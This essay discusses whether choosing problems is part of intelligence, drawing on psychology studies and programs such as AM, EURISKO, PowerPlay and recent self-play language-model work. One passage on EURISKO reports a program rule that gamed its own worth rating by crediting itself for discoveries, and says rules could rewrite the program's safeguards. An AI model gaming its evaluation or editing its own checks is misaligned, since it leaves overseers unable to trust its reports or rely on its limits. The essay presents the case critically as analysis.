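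Choosing also takes time that the solver could spend on solving. How long to spend choosing is another decision, and so is how long to spend on that one. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013), a paper on reasoning with limited resources, calls the question of when to stop thinking Hamlet's problem. The paper discusses it alongside the problem of turning stones, which is how to know which stones to leave unturned without turning them over. It proposes that at some level "one has to take one's chances". The reasoner considers arguments until it finds one for acting now. By then it will have missed some relevant matters and wasted time on irrelevant ones. A procedure like this can end deliberation without a further decision to stop, but it does not supply the values that the arguments depend on.

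Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that supplying those values is not part of intelligence. *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (Omeonga wa Kayembe, 2025) takes the opposite view. It argues that human intelligence combines problem solving with "problem-seeking", which it describes as a bodily function that identifies needs such as food or self-fulfilment. The paper's data are descriptions of 157 YouTube videos about AI, so they cannot show how people choose problems.

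The argument is right that many human goals come from the body, and bodily needs explain why some problems matter to us. But a fish also gets hungry, and a person who gets hungrier does not become more intelligent. More intelligent people are better at working out which problems to solve to meet those needs, and Simon's account covers this ability.

### Turning a situation into a problem

Problems A and B were already separate and clearly stated, which is rare in real situations. Fleming's dish had a label, a size and a position on the bench, and nothing marked the dying bacteria near the mould as the important part. Somebody had to pick them out before anyone could ask what was killing them.

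Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that picking out what matters is not computation. They call the process *relevance realisation*, a term that one of them, John Vervaeke, had helped to introduce earlier. All living things do it, in their view, and no algorithm can do it completely. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Heuristics can guide a search only if the solver already has a goal, a set of possible actions and a space to search.
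2. To set these up, the solver has to decide which features of its situation are relevant.
3. Nobody can list all the possibly relevant features in advance, and the relevant ones have nothing in common from one situation to the next.
4. If finding them is another search, that search needs its own space, and the solver must decide what is relevant to that, and so on for ever.
5. An algorithm always works within a framework that somebody has supplied. Living things manage to create one, so what they do cannot be an algorithm.

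Relevance also depends on the creature. To a paramecium, a single-celled organism that has to drill its way through water, the water is as thick as syrup. A porpoise hardly notices the thickness but has to deal with currents and drag. Jaeger and colleagues think such conditions matter to living things because they must constantly rebuild themselves to stay alive. On their view, an algorithm has nothing to lose, so nothing is good, bad or relevant for it.

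If they are right, Simon had the order wrong, because solvers would have to turn a situation into a problem before any search could start. A search among problems could not then explain how solvers do this.

*Closing the Loop* (2024), a paper on the origin of life and open-ended evolution, accepts that algorithms cannot fully capture relevance realisation. It objects that Jaeger and colleagues consider only Turing machines and conventional computers, and ignore unconventional computation. It suggests that living things may adapt by a process that goes beyond what a Turing machine can compute. This reply still treats the process as computation, but nobody has built a device that computes anything a Turing machine cannot.

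*Realize What Matters* (2026) is in effect a practical reply. It turns Vervaeke's theory into computational principles for organising large amounts of information, so that a system can concentrate on what matters for its task. Jaeger and colleagues, who accept that programs can imitate parts of relevance realisation, could answer that this is only imitation. The system also starts with a task, which already does much to determine what is relevant.

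A more basic problem with the argument from regress is that it also applies to living things. If deciding what is relevant always required an earlier decision about relevance, a bacterium could never begin. Jaeger and colleagues avoid this by saying that an organism does not search for what is relevant in that way. It responds to some things and ignores others because of how evolution has shaped its organisation. But then a regress can end in a disposition that the solver already has, and a program can also get dispositions from its programmers or from training. The regress rules out a machine that works out everything from nothing, but no organism does that either.

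The third step of the argument is also weaker than it looks. No animal needs a complete theory of relevance for every situation, though it may well be impossible to write one down. People are good at noticing what matters in many situations and poor at it in others. Luchins's students, for example, overlooked an easy subtraction because five practice problems had taught them to attend to the wrong thing. The argument does not show that an algorithm could not do as well as people do. The games in ARC-AGI-3 provide a limited test, since players have to discover which objects matter, and machines now do this very well. Success there does not refute Jaeger and colleagues, who would call each game a "small world" because its designers fixed every possible move in advance.

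Their claim that relevance depends on goals is much more convincing. The mould mattered to Fleming because he wanted to understand bacteria, while someone who only wanted clean dishes would have seen it as dirt. But a program can also have a goal, and some facts will help it reach that goal while others will not. Jaeger and colleagues reply that such a goal comes from outside and is not the machine's own. Even if they are right, a solver can be very good at working out what is relevant to a goal that someone else gave it.

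## Experiments on how people find problems

Csikszentmihalyi and Jacob Getzels produced the best-known evidence that finding problems differs from solving them by watching students draw at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago in the 1960s. If finding problems is a separate ability, some people who solve problems well should be poor at finding them, and intelligence tests should be poor predictors of problem finding. Psychologists have seldom tested this. Abdulla (2016), in *A Systematic Review and a Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Problem Finding*, counted publications from 1950 to 2015 by title and found 16,848 on problem solving and 125 on problem finding.

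### Thirty-one art students

The students were 31 men in their last two years at the school, some of whom were already exhibiting their work or had won prizes. Each came alone to a studio with two tables. One held 27 objects, including a bunch of grapes, a gear shift, an antique book and a floppy velvet hat. The student chose as many objects as he liked, arranged them on the empty table and made a drawing, with no time limit. An observer took notes and photographs as he worked.

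Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels scored three kinds of behaviour before the student began to draw and three while he was drawing. Five artists and critics, who did not know the students' identities, then rated each drawing for originality, craftsmanship and overall value. The scores correlated with two of these ratings as follows:

| Stage | What the researchers scored | Originality | Craftsmanship |
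|---|---|---|---|
| Before drawing | Number of objects handled | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| | How rarely other students chose the same objects | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| | How closely he explored them, such as by folding the hat | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| | All three combined | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| While drawing | How late the drawing's final structure appeared | 0.08 | −0.18 |
| | Changing paper or materials, or rearranging the objects | 0.37 | 0.01 |
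| | Differences between the arrangement and the drawing | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| | All three combined | 0.38 | 0.12 |

Students who explored more before drawing made more original drawings, but their craftsmanship was not much better. We should expect this result if finding problems and solving them are different abilities, assuming craftsmanship reflects skill at solving a visual problem once the artist has set it.

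However, the ratings for originality and craftsmanship correlated 0.76, so mostly the same students did well on both. Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels therefore calculated the correlation between exploration before drawing and originality with the other two ratings held constant, and reported 0.67. That figure looks too high, because the paper's other correlations imply about 0.46. The table that reports 0.67 also gives the number of students as 38 rather than 31. Even a correlation of 0.46 would not easily arise by chance.

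All these figures are imprecise because there were so few students. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation of 0.54 runs from about 0.23 to 0.75. The judges agreed only modestly. A single judge's originality ratings had a reliability of 0.31, although the five judges' combined ratings reached 0.69. One judge equated originality with "honesty" and "naivete".

Some of the scores also overlap with what the judges were rating. A student who drew something that was not on the table scored highly for departing from his arrangement, and the judges could rate the drawing as original for the same reason. This overlap cannot explain the result for the number of objects handled, because the judges never saw that.

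Students who tried out many objects tended to make more original drawings, but how late a drawing's final structure appeared had almost no correlation with its originality. Later accounts describe a result that these figures do not support. Csikszentmihalyi wrote that experts preferred drawings that ended up looking nothing like their first strokes. The MIT Press Reader similarly contrasts students who seemed to know from the start what they would draw with others who kept experimenting and had to rush to finish.

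The six scores may not measure one ability, since their average correlation with one another was only 0.26. A student who explored the objects thoroughly might then draw them without changing anything. Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels themselves warned against concluding that touching many objects causes originality.

The students did not find a problem entirely on their own, because the researchers had asked them for a still life. Twenty-three of the 31 said the conditions differed little or not at all from how they usually worked. Kovar (1983), in *The Relationship of Perceptual-Cognitive, Affective and Bio-Social Factors to Artistic Success*, points out that nobody knows whether the same students would have produced work of very different quality outside the experiment. The experiment shows how people fill in a loosely specified task, which is only part of what Csikszentmihalyi meant when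 he argued against Simon that finding the problem is the critical step in science.

### What became of the students

According to The MIT Press Reader, the researchers traced 27 of the students five years after graduation. They asked whether each had a dealer, gallery shows, painting sales, or work in museums. The students who had done more problem finding at art school were far more successful. Of the 11 who had done the least, eight had left art altogether.

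HKU's *Problem finding in art*, an extract from a textbook by the psychologist Keith Sawyer, reports that about half of the students had stopped doing art by then. If 13 or 14 of the 27 had stopped, that was eight of the 11 weakest problem finders and five or six of the other 16. The correlation between problem finding and staying in art would then be about 0.35 to 0.41. If the two were unrelated, a difference at least this large in the same direction would still occur by chance between 4 and 8 per cent of the time.

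After 18 years, some of the most promising students were working in real estate or remodelling old houses. One was a successful plumbing contractor and another designed sweaters in Paris. The wider research at the school also included women, who scored higher than the men on creativity tests and whose teachers thought them more promising. None of the women was exhibiting or known professionally 18 years later, while at least six of the men were becoming established.

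Csikszentmihalyi concluded that explaining such careers requires considering the community that judges the work as well as the person's creativity. Artistic success is also a poor measure of ability because it depends on whom dealers and critics accept. Leaving art is not a clear sign of failure either. Sternberg's definition of intelligence includes selecting a suitable environment, so by that definition an artist who moved into a thriving plumbing business may have made an intelligent choice.

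### Problem finding and creativity

Other researchers have had mixed results with similar methods. HKU reports that in 1985 Moore found the same pattern in middle-school pupils, whose problem finding predicted more original compositions. But Abdulla describes a 1976 study by Bouchard and Drauden that used a method much like the Chicago one and found a negative relationship between formulating problems and solving them.

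*Problem Finding and Creativity* (Abdulla, Paek and colleagues, 2018) combined 40 studies with a total of 6,649 participants, from children to adults. The average correlation between problem finding and creativity was 0.22 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.11 to 0.32), so variation in one accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other (0.22² = 0.048).

The correlation varied widely across studies. It depended on the participants' age, the kind of problem they had to find, and how researchers scored *divergent thinking*, the ability to produce many different ideas. A divergent thinking test might ask someone to list all the square things they can think of. Abdulla and colleagues note that tests like this present people with a problem, and call for tests that use ill-defined problems.

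This is reasonable evidence of a weak general link between problem finding and creativity. It does not settle whether problem finding is separate from problem solving, because not all the studies compared the two. A correlation with listing square things is also weak evidence about whether someone can find a good problem in physics.

### Problem finding and intelligence scores

The most direct way to compare solving problems with finding them is to have people solve an intelligence test and then write a new item for it. In 1984 the psychologist Smilansky did this with Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which each item is a grid of figures with one missing. In a simple item, the shapes might gain a side from left to right and get darker from top to bottom. The solver has to infer both rules to work out the missing figure, while the item's writer has to invent them. Smilansky found no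 clear link between solving the test well and inventing good items.

In *Solving and creating Raven Progressive Matrices*, Jaarsveld, Lachmann and colleagues (2010) asked 511 children aged 4 to 12 to solve matrix puzzles and to invent their own. Older children were better at combining rules, both in the puzzles they solved and in those they invented. Because most abilities improve with age, this does not show that the two abilities are correlated among children of the same age.

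The Creativity Post's *Both Convergent and Divergent Thinking are Necessary for Creativity* describes a later study by some of the same researchers, in which 205 children in the first four years of school solved Raven items and invented their own. The researchers scored the rules in each invented item separately from the variety of its figures. Children with higher scores for rules tended to do better on the Raven test, while those with higher scores for variety tended to do better on a drawing test of creativity. So whether inventing problems appears to be part of intelligence may depend on which qualities of the problems researchers score.

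In 1975, Patricia Arlin compared the questions people raised about an ill-defined situation with their ability to use what the psychologist Jean Piaget called formal operations, meaning systematic abstract reasoning. Everyone who asked the best questions could reason formally, but some people who could reason formally asked poor questions. Arlin concluded that formal reasoning is necessary for good problem finding but not sufficient. Kovar notes that many people who could not reason formally were still middling problem finders. According to Abdulla, researchers who repeated Arlin's study found no relationship between formal reasoning and problem finding.

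Studies of eminent professionals offer more indirect evidence. *Cognitive Processes in Creativity* (Hayes, 1990) reports a comparison of outstanding chemists and mathematicians with colleagues of the same age, education and experience. The outstanding group published eight times as much but did not have higher IQs. One explanation is that intelligence stops mattering for creative work above an IQ of perhaps 120. Hayes suggests an alternative, that people need high IQs mainly to get the degrees these jobs require.

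Neither explanation shows that outstanding scientists are better at finding problems, since they may simply work harder. The people compared also had fairly similar IQs, which makes any correlation between IQ and scientific success harder to detect. If the correlation were 0.5 in the whole population, it would fall to about 0.28 among professionals whose IQs varied half as much. Hayes thought it plausible that creative people set themselves better tasks than less creative people do, but knew of no study that had compared the two groups' tasks.

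### How scientists choose problems

Scientists' publications show what they chose to work on when nobody was testing them. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) studied the chemicals and chemical relationships that appear in biomedical articles. A scientist can introduce a new chemical or a new relationship, or study known ones in more depth. Riskier strategies, which explored new relationships, were less common. The resulting papers were more likely to be ignored, but also more likely to have a large impact.

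The distribution of strategies hardly changed even as chemical knowledge grew enormously. But a risky project that fails may never produce a paper, so scientists probably take more risks than published papers show.

Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015), in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, asked how well scientists' choices of experiments serve science. They treated knowledge as a network that experiments uncover, and used millions of biomedical articles published over 30 years to infer how scientists choose the next experiment. Scientists mostly stayed close to well-known, important molecules. The researchers found that taking more risks and repeating less work would uncover the network faster than this strategy, especially in mature fields.

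The comparison does not show that individual scientists choose badly, because they also want recognition. Suppose two researchers can each solve either problem A, which brings 12 units of recognition, or problem B, which brings 5. If both work on A and share the credit, each gets 6. Either would get only 5 by switching to B, so both stay with A. Together they produce results worth 12, but they would have produced 17 if one of them had worked on B. Both have chosen well for themselves, and a more intelligent researcher with the same aims would make the same choice.

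In *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016) use economic models to analyse how scientists choose problems. They find that self-interest can spread researchers efficiently across problems but does not guarantee it. Even sharing partial results can delay a solution if it discourages important researchers from taking up the problem.

Publication records also provide little evidence of a scientist's judgement. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* models a career in which a scientist has one fixed probability of returning to an earlier topic and another of moving beyond neighbouring topics. The model does not represent how promising a topic is. If a process like this can produce a realistic career, a sensible-looking mixture of old and new topics is not evidence that a scientist chooses problems well.

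### What a correlation would prove

One argument implies that intelligence test results cannot show whether problem finding is part of intelligence. A test item needs an answer that nobody can reasonably dispute, so its writer has to decide beforehand what the problem is and what counts as solving it. Hambrick and colleagues call such problems well defined, as in adding two numbers or filling out a tax return. Planning for retirement is ill defined. If every item is well defined, the tests sample only one kind of problem, and the positive correlations between test scores show only that people who solve some well-defined problems tend to solve others.

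This argument is right if psychologists have only the test scores. A general factor summarises the tests they included, so they cannot tell from it whether they left something out. But they can measure problem finding separately and compare it with the scores, as Smilansky did.

Problem finding is hard to measure without turning it into another well-defined problem. If a researcher scores an invented Raven item by counting its rules, a child who knows this can raise the score by adding more rules. Expert judges can recognise merits that no scoring rule anticipated, but the Chicago judges often disagreed. Judges might also have to wait decades before they could assess scientific problems.

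Suppose somebody overcame these difficulties and found a correlation of 0.8 between problem finding and intelligence scores. Intelligence tests would then already identify most good problem finders, and adding problem finding to the definition would change few people's rank. But the correlation would not make problem finding part of intelligence, just as arms are not part of legs even though people with long arms tend to have long legs. We also could not infer much about machines from it, because they can have one ability without the other.

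A low correlation would not prove that problem finding lies outside intelligence either. The measure of problem finding might be unreliable, or the participants might be too similar. Problem finding could also require formal reasoning even if the two were only moderately correlated. For example, a group of 100 people might include 50 who can reason formally. If 20 of those 50 find good problems and none of the other 50 do, the correlation is only 0.5, even though everyone who finds good problems can reason formally.

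If good measures of finding and solving problems still correlated weakly, that would be a practical reason to keep the two concepts separate, as it was with intelligence and motivation. A single score would not distinguish a brilliant solver who works on trivial questions from someone who asks excellent questions but cannot answer them. But someone who defines intelligence to include finding problems could accept this and conclude that existing tests measure only part of intelligence.

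## Machines that choose problems and machines that are given them

Some programs have picked their own problems, mostly small ones. In 2026 AI systems solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, but people had posed all of them.

### AM's agenda

The best known early program that chose its own problems is AM, which Douglas Lenat wrote for his doctorate at Stanford. Lenat (1976) treated mathematical discovery as a heuristic search. Unlike the Logic Theorist, AM had no theorem to prove. It started with elementary concepts such as set, list, equality and union, and was meant to learn more about them and define new ones.

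AM stored each concept as a form with blanks for its definition, examples, generalisations and conjectures, plus a number for its worth. Nearly everything the program did was an attempt to fill in a blank. It worked in a loop:

1. Take the top task from the *agenda*, a ranked list. A typical task was to find examples of prime numbers.
2. Set a limit on the time and memory for that task.
3. Collect the rules that apply to the task and run them. AM had about 240 rules, each with conditions and an action.
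4. Record the results. A rule could fill in a blank, create a new concept, or add a task to the agenda along with a reason for doing it.

A task's rank depended on the worth of its concept and the reasons for doing it. When a rule proposed the same task again, the task's rank rose only if the reason was new.

AM's discovery of the prime numbers is an example of this loop. The program had been listing the divisors of various numbers. One of its rules applied to any operation that had given more than 10 different results on more than 100 inputs. If one of those results was extreme or otherwise special, the rule made a new concept out of the inputs that produced it. The number 6 has four divisors (1, 2, 3 and 6), 9 has three, and 7 has two. AM already had a concept for sets with exactly two members, so it defined the numbers with exactly two divisors, which are the primes. It later conjectured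 that every number breaks down into primes in only one way.

Lenat also changed how AM chose its tasks. When the program picked at random among the top twenty tasks, it made interesting discoveries about three times more slowly. When it picked at random from the whole agenda, it ended up working on pointless tasks. The rules and starting concepts stayed the same, so the difference came from which task AM took up next. Few other experiments isolate the effect of choosing problems so well.

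Lenat set the standard for what AM treated as interesting. About a quarter of the rules dealt with what deserves attention, and he chose the ratings for each kind of reason and each kind of task, though he reported that the exact numbers made little difference. Even so, he had not thought of most of the tasks that AM took up, and by Block's principle about machines that work from general rules, AM deserves the credit for choosing them. But AM could not have decided that some other kind of mathematics was more interesting than the kind it was built to favour.

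### What AM rediscovered

AM's results included the natural numbers, arithmetic, the primes and a version of Goldbach's conjecture. Mathematicians had known all of these for centuries, and AM had more human help in reaching them than a reader might guess from the list.

Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, examined how AM arrived at numbers. The program had a test for whether two lists are equal and produced a weaker test for whether they are the same size. A rule called CANONIZE then built a function that turns lists of the same size into equal lists by replacing every item with the letter T. The list "cat, dog, hat" becomes "T, T, T", as does every other list of three things. Lenat named the resulting lists "Numbers". In Haase's view, Lenat, not AM, connected a row of Ts with the idea of size. CANONIZE never worked again, because it recognised only a handful of simple changes to lists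 and could do nothing with what it had produced.

In *EURISKO*, a 1983 paper on the program that followed AM, Lenat attached little significance to AM's discovery of arithmetic. AM had started with the concept of a collection that can contain the same item several times, which is the natural way to represent numbers.

Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. AM restricted addition to primes and found that the sums matched the even numbers. The computer scientist Alan Bundy pointed out that in the examples Lenat printed, the conjecture is only that every even number is the sum of *some number* of primes. That is trivial, because any even number is a sum of 2s (8 = 2 + 2 + 2 + 2). AM could easily have reached Goldbach's conjecture by the same steps. But it had no concept of proof, so it could not find out that the weaker statement can be proved in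 one line, while Goldbach's had remained unproved since 1742.

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM as a case study of a wider fault in artificial intelligence research, where people built large, impressive programs without stating clearly what made them work. They found AM's techniques somewhat obscure and suggested that Lenat had designed its concepts and rules to produce the discoveries he reported. Lenat denied this, saying that he had designed almost all the concepts and rules before writing the program, and that AM missed some discoveries he expected and made others he did not. But he admitted that the write-up was sloppy in places, and that some rules listed separately in the thesis were single large blocks of code, so that AM had about 150 rules if each block is counted as one.

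This reply answers the charge of rigging better than the charge of obscurity. Haase, for example, credits the discovery of primes to a different rule, which fires when some but not all examples of one concept are also examples of another. AM may have found the primes in both ways, but outsiders could not easily tell. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success because it showed interesting and novel behaviour, but a methodological failure because nobody did the follow-up studies needed to explain that behaviour.

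### Why AM stalled

After its early discoveries, AM produced less and less of interest. Lenat first thought this was because it had opened up new fields without finding new rules for exploring them. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown added a deeper explanation based on how a program represents its concepts.

AM defined each concept by a short program in the language Lisp. The definition of a set of sets, for instance, checked that a thing was a set and that each of its members was a set. AM could generalise this by replacing "set" with "list", which gave another sensible concept, lists of lists. Lisp suits mathematics so well that small changes to a useful definition often produce another useful one. Lenat concluded that AM had really been exploring short Lisp programs, which made its success look "much more like a fluke". As AM built on its own results, the definitions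 grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes to them seldom produced anything worthwhile.

Levin's search has the same problem with long programs. The diagnosis also means that AM's standard of interest deserves only part of the credit for AM's good choices, because the language supplied many good candidates. With a less suitable language, AM would have been ranking poor candidates by the same standard.

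AM also lacked any larger goal. Mathematicians often discover new concepts while trying to solve a particular problem. Centuries of failed attempts on Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, produced much important algebra. If a concept helps with a hard problem, mathematicians know it is valuable. AM never tried to solve hard problems, so it had to choose which concepts to pursue using only general rules, such as a preference for extreme cases. If this is right, choosing problems well depends partly on being able to solve them.

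### EURISKO and the rule that credited itself

EURISKO was Lenat's attempt to have a program discover rules as well as concepts. At first he let rules like AM's modify one another, and the results were terrible, because some rules had conditions or actions more than a page long. Over six years he broke the rules into smaller parts, until the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3. Small changes then began to produce useful rules.

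The program also chose among broad topics, initially eight, and stayed with one for minutes, hours or, rarely, days of computing. Lenat's sensible reason for this persistence was that fields tend to go quiet between bursts of discovery, so a researcher who leaves whenever progress slows will make only superficial discoveries in many fields. Users could ask EURISKO to work on something, but it treated the request as a task with very high priority, and another task could still come first. Csikszentmihalyi wanted a creative computer to be able to refuse problems. EURISKO could at least postpone them, but this ability hardly seems to make it more intelligent.

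EURISKO's most famous success came on a problem that Lenat gave it. In the wargame Traveller, each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand, and EURISKO used over a thousand hours of computing to design fleets. Its fleet won a national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a new fleet. The journalist George Johnson wrote that EURISKO had discovered its design principles itself, "with some help from its inventor".

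EURISKO used simulated battles to test which ideas worked. For example, it first rated energy guns at 500 out of 1,000. In dozens of simulations, ships with enough armour were immune to these guns and ships that carried them kept losing, so the rating fell to 100.

The ratings of EURISKO's own rules had no such outside check. One of the first rules it created soon reached a worth of 999, nearly the maximum, but Lenat could not see what was so good about it. Whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. Rules could change any of the program's code, including any safeguard, so Lenat set aside a small part of the code that rules could not change. Another rule was to delete all machine-made rules because they were terrible, and EURISKO happened to delete that rule among the first.

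If a solver can change its own standard of interest, the easiest way to meet that standard may be to change it. The rule that credited itself scored very well on the test meant to pick out good ideas, but it contributed no good ideas. The ability to revise one's own standards is therefore not a sign of intelligence unless there is some other way to tell whether the revision was an improvement.

### PowerPlay

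Jürgen Schmidhuber took almost the opposite approach and removed human ideas of what is interesting. Schmidhuber (2013), in *PowerPlay*, describes a procedure that looks for the simplest problem its current solver cannot solve. It took its inspiration from babies, who move their eyes and fingers to see what happens and get bored once they know. Each round goes as follows:

1. A search procedure produces a candidate program and gives it a limited amount of time.
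2. The candidate writes a task, including a test for whether a solver has completed it.
3. It makes a change to the current solver.
4. It tries to show that the old solver fails the new task, and that the changed solver can do the new task and every earlier one.
5. If it succeeds, PowerPlay keeps the task and the changed solver, and a new round begins. If not, the search moves on to another candidate.

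Some versions order the candidates by Levin's method, so that short, fast programs come first. PowerPlay chooses the first problem that passes. A task can also be to solve an old problem in less time or with less storage, which lets the solver improve without learning anything new.

Factoring gives a simple illustration. Suppose the solver begins by trying only 2 as a divisor, and every task is to find a factor of some number that has one. Taking the smallest number that defeats the solver each time, the rounds would go like this:

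| New task: find a factor of | Change to the solver | Other numbers it can now factor |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | also try 3 | 15, 21, 27 |
| 25 | also try 5 | 35, 55, 65 |
| 49 | also try 7 | 77, 91, 119 |
| 121 | also try 11 | 143, 187, 209 |

The procedure never sets 91 as a task, because the solver can already factor it once it has learned to try 7. Replacing the growing list with a shorter rule, "try every number in turn", may eventually become worthwhile if the time limits on the old tasks allow it. The solver can then factor any number in principle, so PowerPlay has to search for tasks elsewhere. A mathematician might notice that 9, 25, 49 and 121 are the squares of successive primes and ask whether the list ever ends, but the procedure gives that question no priority.

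The condition about earlier tasks keeps practice from doing the kind of harm it did to Luchins's students. Retesting the solver on every old task after each change would be slow, so PowerPlay can record which parts of the solver each task uses and retest only the tasks that a change might affect. Because PowerPlay accepts tasks that are quick to check first, the solver tends to develop fairly independent parts.

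*First Experiments with PowerPlay* (Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2012) describes two small versions of the system. In one, a neural network labelled each point in a square as 0 or 1. To invent a task, the program picked a point and required the network to switch its label. The program used roughly half its search time to simplify the network. At first a straight line separated the two labels, but the boundary became more crooked as the easy tasks ran out.

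In the other version, a network moved a small viewing window over a photograph of the city of Lugano. Each task was to respond to a given set of inputs with a sequence of movements and then stop in a particular internal state. On an ordinary PC, the network invented and learned 67 new sequences in eight hours.

PowerPlay therefore formulates, selects and solves problems without a human setting the individual tasks. Users decide which kinds of task and solver are possible, and the designer supplied the standard for choosing among tasks: a task must be new to the solver and take little computation to find, solve and check. The chosen tasks meet that standard perfectly, but they are trivial, since nobody needed a network that could label an arbitrary point 1 instead of 0.

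Schmidhuber hopes that skills learned in play will later help with problems that matter to someone, as they seem to do in children. He acknowledges that self-made tasks will not help with some outside problems and may even slow the solver down. The small experiments do not settle this, but they show that being able to choose problems is not enough for intelligence, even if it is a large part of it.

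### Self-made problems as practice

Researchers working with language models have since found good evidence for Schmidhuber's hope. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had one model both invent small programming puzzles and solve them, and checked its answers by running the programs. The model got no reward for inventing a puzzle that it always or never solved. For any other puzzle, the reward was 1 minus its success rate, so it got 0.75 for a puzzle it solved in two attempts out of eight, but only 0.125 for one it solved in seven. After training only on its own problems, a model with 7 billion parameters raised its average on a set of mathematics tests from 23.9 to 39.1 per cent, even though the puzzles were about programming.

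Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma used a similar idea for conjectures in *STP* (2025). Their model wrote mathematical statements in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and tried to prove them. Training favoured conjectures that the model could only just prove. The model then proved 28.5 per cent of the statements in a large public collection, compared with 13.2 per cent for the previous best method, which practised only on statements that people supplied.

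In both cases, choosing problems made the system better at solving other problems, which is a stronger result than any from AM or PowerPlay. The designers had set that goal, and the invented puzzles and conjectures were useful only as practice for it. The ability to pick problems of the right difficulty is probably part of being a good learner, but it is still far from the ability to see which problems are important.

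### Solving what others posed

Mathematical results from 2026 show what a system can do with problems it did not choose. The model behind OpenAI's October release was given roughly 4,000 problems, most with a single prompt each, and it solved or made progress on 372, about 9 per cent of them. OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow in September, and the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, was proved with AI in November. Both were among the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000.

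In 1939 George Dantzig, a student at Berkeley, arrived late for a statistics class and copied two problems from the blackboard, assuming they were homework. They were well-known unsolved problems, and he solved both. Dantzig showed no judgement in choosing them, since he didn't know there was a choice, but nobody would say his solutions showed less intelligence for that reason.

Someone who thinks that intelligence requires problem selection can reply that Dantzig was able to choose problems, whether or not he did so that day, and that he chose many in his later career. We can't tell from single prompts whether OpenAI's model has the same ability, because nobody asked it to choose. This reply is fair, but if the model turned out to be hopeless at choosing problems, the definition would deny intelligence to a system that solved problems the best human experts had failed to solve. A definition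 that departs so far from ordinary usage would probably fail Carnap's first criterion. We could stay much closer to ordinary usage by counting problem selection as one of several parts of intelligence, and allowing that a solver can be intelligent without it.

The models must also have chosen many subproblems. A proof that runs to dozens of pages depends on intermediate results that the original question does not mention, and a solver has to guess which of these are true, provable and useful. The Logic Theorist chose among a few candidates, whereas the new systems have to choose among far more. So the 2026 results show only that a solver can do without choosing the original problem, not that it can do without judgement about problems.

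Attempts that take little computing also reduce the need to choose. A researcher who has time to try every problem doesn't have to compare how much each one matters and how likely it is to be solved. At about three hours of computing each, 4,000 problems take 12,000 hours, which is 500 days if they run one after another but an afternoon if they all run at once. However, trying everything works only on a list of reasonable length, and the number of possible mathematical questions is infinite. People had already done most of the selecting when they judged these few thousand worth asking.

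### What is left to mathematicians

David Harvey, whose multiplication record fell in October, described solving hard problems as only one part of mathematical research. Mathematicians have long said that another part is *taste*, a sense of which questions and results are worth having. In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), G. H. Hardy gave an example of a result he thought was not. The numbers 8,712 and 9,801 are the only four-figure numbers that are whole multiples of their reversals (8,712 = 4 × 2,178 and 9,801 = 9 × 1,089). Hardy thought this suited puzzle columns but was of no interest to mathematicians, because it leads to no further mathematics. He thought a serious theorem connects ideas that matter in many parts of mathematics.

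William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the purpose of mathematicians' work is to help people understand mathematics, rather than to produce theorems. He had learned this from experience. As a young man he proved so many results so quickly in the theory of foliations that others left the area, and he heard that people were advising students to avoid it because he was "cleaning it out", although plenty of interesting questions remained. He later put more effort into explaining his ideas and helping others enter the subject. If Thurston was right, even a large number of correct proofs leaves much of the work undone if nobody has understood them, and a problem may be worth choosing because people would learn something from working on it.

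Machines may still be able to acquire taste. Hardy's test partly involves predicting which ideas will turn out to be connected with others, and a system can learn to predict. Mathematicians learn which theorems are serious from teachers, from colleagues and from reading thousands of results that others thought worth publishing. A language model has been trained on far more of those results than any person has read.

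### Teaching a machine taste

Recent experiments have begun to test whether machines can learn taste. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025), George Tsoukalas and colleagues returned to AM's task of building up number theory from simple concepts. They had a language model propose programs for scoring interestingness, kept those that led to better discoveries and had the model improve on them. The resulting programs worked notably better than ones people had written by hand. People no longer wrote the scoring rules, but they still decided what counted as a good discovery, namely concepts that mathematicians already recognise.

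*A Matter of Interest* (Shubhra Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' judgements of how interesting various problems were with those of members of the public and competitors from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Many models broadly agreed with people on average, but most did not reproduce the spread of human opinion, and their reasons matched people's only weakly. The comparison measures how human a model's taste is rather than how good it is, because disagreeing with the average is not necessarily a mistake in matters of taste.

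Predictions about research are easier to score because they can be right or wrong. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained a model to predict which of two competing research ideas from AI papers had performed better in experiments. They trained it on 6,000 pairs of ideas, and it was right on 77 per cent of the 1,585 test pairs, which appeared after its original training data ended. On a set of questions about language processing, it scored 64.4 per cent, while human experts scored 48.9 per cent, no better than chance. Leading models without the special training also did no better than chance on the full test.

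This is strong evidence that a machine can learn to judge which ideas will succeed, and it suggests that experts are worse at this than they may think. In terms of the earlier example, the model learned to estimate the chance of success for problems A and B, but not how much either is worth.

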